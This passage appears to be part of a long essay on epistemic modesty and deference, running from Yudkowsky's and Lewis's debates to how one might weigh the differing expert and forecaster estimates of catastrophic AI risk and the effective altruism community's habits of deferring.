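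Yudkowsky's main example of an outsider spotting such a failure was the Bank of Japan. He had little background in economics, but economics blogs, especially Scott Sumner's, convinced him that the Bank was creating too little money and costing Japan trillions of dollars. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else could correct their policy or profit from knowing that it was wrong. In 2013, under a new governor, the Bank set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that real output, which had been trending down, then grew by 2.3%, and he treated this as confirmation.

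Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. Barnett saw no clear change in the trend afterwards, but did not dispute that the Bank should have created more money. Sumner replied that there was substantial evidence the new policy had helped, but thought "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. So Yudkowsky may have picked the right economist but still misjudged how much was at stake.

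It is also unclear that modesty would have led to a different verdict, since Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too. A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* argued that even someone who couldn't follow the economics should side with economists who had a good record over a central bank with poor incentives. Scott Aaronson made a related point about institutions in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, arguing that contrarianism can make sense when many experts may already know you are right but something stops them acting on it. Lewis's rule is to follow what experts believe, which in such a case differs from what their institutions do.

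In Yudkowsky's other main example, he had no experts on his side. A standard lightbox did not relieve his wife's severe winter depression, but a stay in sunny Chile did. He found no studies of much brighter indoor lighting, so he spent about $600 and put up 130 bulbs. Her symptoms mostly disappeared the first winter. This is only one patient, and an epistemically modest person could have run the same experiment, since a cheap treatment can be worth trying even if it will probably fail.

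Yudkowsky did not expect people to outdo experts often. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, he wrote that it is far easier to pick the right side in a dispute between experts than to make an original contribution, just as it is easier to pick the winner of a 50-kilometre race than to win it. He thought people could pick sides often, could improve on the available solutions to a personal problem about once a year, and in most cases would substantially advance their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime. He also reported his mistakes, such as losing a $25 bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson.

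### His arguments against modesty as a general rule

Yudkowsky objected more generally that modesty makes people ignore evidence about themselves. He imagined a rule that anyone who thinks they reason better than average must assume they are as fallible as the average person who thinks so, whatever training or experience sets them apart. By the same logic, if people are dreaming a third of the times they think they are awake, you should now believe there is a one-third chance that you are asleep. But you can be more confident than that that you are awake, because being awake gives you evidence that dreamers lack.

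The usual reply is that a crank could also claim to have special evidence. Yudkowsky answered that people can misuse any principle of reasoning, and that cranks won't adopt modesty anyway. He also asked an epistemically modest acquaintance why he didn't believe in God when most people do. The man replied "just no", and Yudkowsky concluded that the man, too, was trusting his own judgement somewhere.

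These arguments work best against a version of modesty that counts everyone's opinion equally. Lewis would let people give weight to their own training if there is evidence that people with such training are more accurate. He could also explain why he disagreed with most of humanity about God, although his explanation depended partly on his own judgement. This leaves open whether rationalists have shown that they can outperform experts.

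### The dispute over track records

In the comments on his essay, Lewis summarised the opposing view as two claims: that apparent experts do so badly on a fair number of subjects that a reasonable rationalist could do better, and that rationalists can reliably identify those subjects. Betting confidently against a consensus makes sense only if both are true. Evidence that institutions often fail supports only the first claim.

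Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, argued against modesty on the grounds that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record. Lewis thought their record supported modesty, since he credited them with one big success, on AI, but little else, and he pointed again to specialists' low opinion of their work. Yudkowsky admitted he had been badly wrong to endorse the writer Gary Taubes's theories of obesity.

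Bensinger suggested that philosophers had been slow to absorb useful ideas from probability and information theory, so people who used those ideas could be ahead of them on several questions at once. Lewis answered that the logical positivists and W. V. Quine had tried similar approaches decades earlier without winning philosophers over, but Bensinger thought the resemblance was loose.

Another participant quoted Shulman as saying that Yudkowsky's approach had repeatedly led him astray. Shulman then clarified that he thought Yudkowsky had had some striking successes but overestimated how often institutions fail, and should check more carefully for good reasons behind their practices. He thought Yudkowsky had checked enough on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where physicists' arguments are public and an outsider can compare them, but not on nutrition.

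A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* proposed settling the many-worlds case by showing Yudkowsky's writings to a random sample of physicists and seeing whether they changed their minds. The commenter recalled a similar test of Yudkowsky's decision theory, in which the philosopher David Chalmers sent a paper on it to half a dozen leading decision theorists and none was impressed. Bensinger preferred to discuss the arguments themselves, but the commenter objected that this assumed outsiders could judge them. The two sides therefore disagreed about what counts as a good record, especially on philosophical questions whose answers nobody can check.

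Lewis allows that some contrarians are better than chance. He compares them to venture capitalists, who make some big gains but lose most of their bets. Suppose a consensus is normally right 95% of the time, but only 75% of the time when a particular contrarian attacks it. The attack is a good reason to investigate, but the consensus is still three times as likely to be right as wrong.

### Demoting people for bad reasoning

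John Halstead argued in the same discussion that you could accept Lewis's principle and still dismiss almost anyone. For example, he thought that supervaluationism, a theory of vague language, was extremely implausible. On this theory, "that is a heap or it isn't" can be true of a borderline pile of sand although neither half is true. Many philosophers who were cleverer than he was and had studied vagueness for longer accepted the theory, but he thought he could explain their mistake, and so could stop treating them as peers on this question.

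Lewis replied that Halstead should instead lose confidence in his own reasons. A crank who thinks there are only as many real numbers as whole numbers could use Halstead's method to conclude that mathematicians are fools. If you think less of people whenever they disagree with you, nobody can correct your errors.

Halstead then imagined an equally intelligent person who denies an obvious truth, such as "if A, then A". This mistake would be a reason to trust them less on the next question, and he saw no reason not to trust them less on this one too. Lewis answered that almost everyone else accepts such truths, so you can trust the person less without relying only on your own opinion.

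In a later Forum post, Halstead gave the example of Geoff and Hilda, who seem equally reliable about sleeping pills until Geoff starts making homeopathic arguments. Lewis's approach would let you trust Geoff less about sleeping pills if he had made those arguments about other medicines. Halstead thought it arbitrary to forbid this when the arguments are about sleeping pills themselves. He argued that you trust Geoff less because homeopathy is unscientific, and that you would agree you shouldn't if you turned out to be wrong about that. He therefore denied that trusting Geoff less gives your opinion extra weight just because it is yours.

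Halstead is right that someone's reasoning is evidence of how reliable they are, and a rule that excluded it would waste information. But Geoff is an easy case, because most medical experts reject homeopathy. Supervaluationism is harder because the specialists themselves seem to be reasoning badly, and a crank who rejects the mathematicians would also say that their proofs are bad.

Halstead replied, much as Yudkowsky had, that the crank goes wrong in such cases because he reasons badly, not because he is allowed to judge other people's arguments. But Lewis cared about how well a policy works for everyone who would follow it, including people who cannot tell that they reason badly. A middle course is to judge methods before looking at conclusions. Halstead's example was the charity evaluator GiveWell, which filters studies by quality and then relies heavily on what the remaining ones find.

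### Whether to be modest about modesty

Since most epistemologists, by Lewis's own account, reject views like his, his rule seems to require him to abandon it.

Lewis offered some defences, which he called incomplete. He suggested that his opponents might be claiming only that people are entitled to stand firm, not that doing so makes them more accurate. This does not fit Kelly's early view well, since someone who has read the evidence correctly would usually become less accurate by moving towards someone who has misread it. Lewis also admitted that a modest person might have to defer about whether accuracy is all that matters. In a footnote, he correctly pointed out that the objection affects only whether one should believe in modesty, not whether it is true, but this doesn't help someone decide what to believe.

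His better defence was that other theories face similar trouble. Suppose you give your peers' views some weight and find that most philosophers give them less. You lower the weight a little, but then you have to apply the new weight to the same disagreement, and you may never settle on an answer. You could avoid this by ignoring disagreement altogether, but then you would learn nothing about collection day from seeing all your neighbours' bins out on a Tuesday.

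Lewis's solution was to be modest about everything except modesty. This exemption does badly on his own tests. Epistemologists already know the arguments for giving peers equal weight, just as economists know the introductory argument against the minimum wage. Lewis described his own reading of the epistemologists' debate as limited, and he did not identify a bias that affects them but not him. A stubborn person could also exempt stubbornness by using one possible defence of Lewis's exemption, that any rule for handling disagreement must exempt itself if people are to follow it consistently.

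Without the exemption, Lewis would have to give up his confidence that your own opinion should never count for more than that of one peer. This might change little in everyday life, because he could keep most of his advice about experts. The philosophical debate is mainly about peers, and a philosopher who thinks you may keep your view when an equal disagrees need not think that a first-year student may do the same when the economics profession disagrees.

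## Whose estimates of AI risk to defer to

Halstead thought AI was another case that counted against modesty. In the comments on Lewis's 2017 essay, he pointed out that effective altruists disagreed with many AI researchers about the risk from AI. He had found the researchers' arguments very weak and had hardly changed his mind, but modesty would still require him to move toward their view. Lewis accepted this implication. He said that degrees of expertise on AI were tricky to weigh, but that people who defer to experts generally do better than people who don't, even when the experts' reasons look bad to them.

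AI was also the one big success that Lewis credited to the rationalists. The two positions are consistent, since one success isn't enough to establish a good record. But anyone who had followed his rule in the early 2000s would probably have missed it.

It is also unclear how much the rule would have changed Halstead's view in 2017. Another commenter cited a survey of machine-learning researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues released that May. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years, and a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The commenter thought effective altruists and AI researchers disagreed less about such probabilities than about what to do about them, because the researchers were more inclined to ignore anything less than about 10% likely. Lewis's rule would not require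 anyone to defer to AI researchers about whether to act on a 5% chance of such an outcome, because that is not a technical question about AI. The commenter expected a technical disagreement only about whether existing safety research was useful.

### How the number depends on the experts

Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question on the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of 1,321 answers was again 5%. The mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. Grace and colleagues cautioned that their respondents were experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*,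 reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone could favour that policy whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%.

Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, are another possible expert class. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better, brought 80 of them together with 89 specialists in various risks, and Hadshar and the institute reported the results. The institute now also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the risk separately for a world where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

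People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2.13% |
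| AI specialists, 2022 | Same | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Same | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Safety summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions differ, not only because the experts do. AI could disempower everyone without killing anybody, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity might leave the rest in control. But the superforecasters and AI specialists answered the same question in 2022, and their medians differed by a factor of more than five. When the Forecasting Research Institute later recruited 22 people who already disagreed, the concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

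No survey shows what AI company staff believe as a group, but some have spoken publicly. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Company staff may have seen systems that outsiders have not, which is a reason to listen to them. But those who make such statements are probably more worried than their colleagues.

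Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support the 10% figure and that it makes a guess look scientific. This is a fair warning against treating the number as a measurement, but it applies equally to the sceptics' 0.12%. Estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is put. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X".

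People who already fear AI are more likely to enter AI safety, so Lewis's reason for discounting the views of philosophers of religion would apply here too. A commenter on the summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, given them memos by central members of that cluster to read, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but agreed that the guest list leaned toward one school of thought.

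However, AI researchers are a selected group too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who expected AI to end in disaster might also avoid building it. So Lewis's rule gives a range of roughly 2% to 25%, and choosing a number within it requires judging how much selection biases each group's estimates.

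### Forecasts that can be scored

A track record would help in deciding whose estimates to defer to, but nobody can have one on extinction. If humanity is still flourishing in 2100, that will hardly show whether 5% or 25% was the better estimate. People can build a track record on AI progress, because many forecasts about it resolve within a few years.

The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than humans by 2047. When the question was about automating all jobs, the median date was more than 69 years later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined to cover only non-physical work, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives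 this century. The safety summit attendees gave a median of 2033 for AI that could automate over 90% of all jobs, including manual ones, so they expected a harder milestone about 17 years sooner than the experts expected AGI.

Recent evidence favours forecasts of faster progress. The institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May the evaluator METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was most of the predicted improvement with more than seven months left.

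People who worry about AI have also forecast its progress fairly well. Epoch AI scored predictions for 2025 from a group in which three-quarters of members gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is some reason to take their longer forecasts seriously, but it is weak evidence about catastrophe, because someone can predict how fast AI improves and still misjudge whether people will be able to control it. Among the summit attendees, those who expected AGI sooner gave only slightly higher estimates of risk, with a correlation of −0.25.

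Scores so far do not show that either superforecasters or specialists are better forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists as an open question whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk.

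One way to use the forecasts that can be checked is to split the question, as Lewis advises. A person could defer to the expert panel on how dangerous each speed of progress would be, and look elsewhere for evidence on how fast progress is. Someone persuaded that progress will be rapid would then adopt the panel's 10% estimate rather than its 2%, without having to trust the safety community about the danger itself.

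### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky's estimate lies far outside this range. In 2022 he wrote that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, responded in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He feared that a deference cascade, in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring, was spreading one man's opinion through the community. Excessive pessimism could make people anxious and lead them to neglect other risks. Yudkowsky had not asked for deference and had often warned against it.

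Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team had also been developing a new programming language for the purpose, and promised in its documentation that it would solve problems no other language could.

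The third example is a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who would find deep insights and write an AI able to rewrite its own code. The AI would soon transform the world without needing much computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, both of which proved central to later progress. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project that Garfinkel considered a dead end.

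Garfinkel also counted the suddenness of this scenario against Yudkowsky, because by 2022 many researchers had come to expect a more gradual transition. That part of the criticism looks weaker now, because the record for task length roughly doubled in under three weeks in spring 2026. But this progress has come from large companies with enormous computing resources, so the basement prediction still looks wrong.

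Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. In later reflections, he said he had read many old documents on the history of AI risk and used the cases that came to mind first. He conceded that he had done little in the post to weigh these failures against Yudkowsky's decades of thought and early insight, so its main conclusion lacked support. He said he might drop another example, about Yudkowsky's use of theorems on rational choice, because commenters had pointed out a more charitable reading.

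Garfinkel still thought the record showed a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. One critic had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high school essay. Garfinkel replied that it was more serious than that, because the forecaster had founded an organisation to prevent the disaster he predicted. He also denied that the first person to take an idea seriously is the best judge of whether it is true, since overconfidence can lead someone to adopt an idea early. He thought that sceptics who changed their minds had at least shown some openness to evidence. His example was Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator who had publicly dismissed AI risk and later analysed why he had been wrong.

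The examples support Garfinkel's modest claim that Yudkowsky's near-certainty should be given less weight. They don't establish how much less, and a selective list could make almost any bold thinker look unreliable.

### Ngo and Shah on what to defer to

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky by the wrong standard. He argued that people who develop new ideas make mistakes that cautious people avoid by making no big claims, and called a mixed record "the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the probability was 5% or 99%.

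Ngo added that judging people by their public predictions penalises those who report their own impressions and rewards those who report what they believe after hearing everyone else. This is a drawback of Lewis's advice that people publish their impressions. If they do, others should not score those impressions as final beliefs.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that people who make decisions need the probabilities. If there is a 99.99% chance that AI will kill everyone, work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, that work matters in half of worlds and is 5,000 times as valuable. Shah had heard only second-hand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99%, and he became less confident of this when someone who knew Yudkowsky's views doubted it.

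In this example, the choice of experts would still matter to a funder comparing the pandemic work with work on AI risk. Raising the estimate of AI risk from 5% to 25% would reduce the value of the pandemic work by only about a fifth, but it would make a fixed proportional cut in AI risk five times as valuable.

Ngo gave a different calculation for funding Yudkowsky's own research. Suppose Yudkowsky gives his key claims a 90% chance of being right, and every other researcher gives them 10%. Someone who ignores Yudkowsky uses 0.1. Someone who halves his confidence and then gives him 30% of the weight gets

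0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2.

The grant then looks only twice as good, a small difference given everything else a funder doesn't know. Shah thought this was a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness. By the same reasoning, if a supporter of deworming were 70% confident that it worked and a critic were 50% confident, their estimates of its value could never differ by more than a factor of 1.4. The method leaves out how much good each thinks deworming would do.

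Ngo then explained that he would take each coherent worldview, work out which actions it supports, and look for a compromise between those actions instead of averaging such estimates. Some of the money could still go to the projects that matter most under a worldview with a small weight, often with little loss under the others. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview a weight of about 15% or 20%. Shah accepted this approach as a reasonable model but pointed out that someone still has to choose the weights. Cutting a worldview's share from 0.5 to 0.3 would reallocate a fifth of the resources.

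Ngo suggested weighting each person's views by how well their past advice would have worked. This is sensible in principle, because a person can predict well and still have no idea what to do. But Shah thought the quality of past advice would be extremely hard to assess, whereas people state many beliefs that others can check. Ngo's approach makes the exact probabilities less important, but it still leaves Garfinkel's question of how much influence Yudkowsky should have.

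A commenter in a later discussion used a numerical example to argue for keeping worldviews intact. Suppose you think a plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, and experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If you average the probabilities and the payoffs separately, you get 50% of $550, or $275. But the plan is worth $900 on your view and $10 on theirs, and the average of those is $455. The commenter concluded that people should rarely act on all-things-considered credences. The example supports only the narrower conclusion that you should not average the parts of a worldview separately when they depend on each other. The better calculation still uses all-things-considered credences, because it gives each view a credence of one half.

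Ngo had once been closer to Lewis. In his 2017 blog post *Epistemic modesty*, he made points similar to those in Lewis's essay and found it "inescapable" that two equally reliable people should split the difference if they have no time to resolve a dispute. But he worried that if you lower your confidence because your reasoning may be flawed, the reasoning behind that correction may be flawed too, and repeated corrections could leave you believing very little. He did not find a solution, and by 2022 he was writing that modest epistemology must be destroyed.

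### Deference within the movement

Bensinger's complaint was broader than Garfinkel's, since he thought the movement deferred too much overall. One Forum user suspected that effective altruists deferred no more than law students or graduate students, and were just more likely to admit it. Someone replied that the level was still high by the movement's professed standards. Another user argued that many people would do more good if they deferred more, because their own projects were worse than those the movement recommended, though this depends on whether the movement is right about which projects are better.

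In 2023 the economist Philip Trammell proposed a test for when effective altruists may trust one another more than outsiders. He started from a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people begin with the same prior and reason perfectly, and this is common knowledge between them, they cannot knowingly disagree, even if one has much more information. The less informed person would learn from the other's opinion without hearing the evidence. So Mark Zuckerberg's doubts about AI risk still count as evidence even if he hasn't studied Yudkowsky's arguments, because he could have deferred to Yudkowsky's greater knowledge and didn't.

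Trammell thought insiders could still have an advantage, because they may know how an unusual belief arose. Suppose half the population are sceptics who start with a credence of 1/3 in some claim, and half are enthusiasts who start at 1/2. Alice investigates, with a 10% chance of finding evidence that justifies raising her credence by 1/6, a 10% chance of finding evidence that justifies lowering it by 1/6, and an 80% chance of learning nothing. She ends with a credence of 1/2.

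An outsider can't tell whether Alice is a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so the outsider should move up by only a ninth of 1/6, or 1/54, which would take a sceptical outsider from 0.33 to about 0.35. A sceptic who knows Alice's starting view can move to 1/2 if she began as a sceptic, but shouldn't move at all if she began as an enthusiast.

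Trammell therefore advised moving toward the movement's unusual beliefs when research produced them, and away from them when its members held them from the beginning. On AI, this favours converts such as Karnofsky over people who always expected a technological catastrophe. Trammell was cautious about the idea of explosive economic growth from AI, which is also more popular in the movement than outside it. Investors have strong reasons to find out why people believe in it, so the obscurity of the research can't easily explain why most of them remained unconvinced.

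One commenter objected that a community might have been right from the beginning. If effective altruists were always more open to possibilities that sounded like science fiction, and these keep coming true, their initial attitude deserves credit. Trammell answered that outsiders can see this record too, so an insider needs some further reason to give it more weight than outsiders do. His test is stricter than common practice, but it is hard to apply because people rarely remember exactly why they came to believe something.

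In November 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on decision theory at Yudkowsky's institute, made a more practical proposal. He wished that when people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he had said it was mainly because Yudkowsky did. He thought deference to Yudkowsky had led the field to invest too much in technical research and too little in persuading people not to build AGI. He saw a similar danger in the belief that AGI would arrive within a decade, which many people seemed to hold because everyone around them did.

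His follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, recommends saying whom you are deferring to, so that critics can argue with that person directly, and what would make you stop deferring. It also recommends sharing the probability you held before adjusting for others' opinions, which is Lewis's remedy for double counting.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, asked why people had deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy at all. Dai had argued against some of Yudkowsky's strategic decisions at the time, and thought that being good at explaining a problem did not make him good at choosing what to do about it. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was not defending the deference. He considered Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject and was arguing that deferring even to him had gone badly. Frustrated, he banned Dai from commenting on his posts. Dai acknowledged partly misunderstanding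 him, but noted that the original post had said people could avoid such failures without deferring less, as long as they admitted to deferring.

Dai was right to question that claim. If a hundred researchers openly follow one person, outsiders will know to count them as one opinion, but all hundred may still be working on the wrong thing. A survey question at the 2026 summit let people choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% of those who answered chose technical safety research, while advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices. That could mean the field has corrected its mistake, or that its members are now following different leaders.
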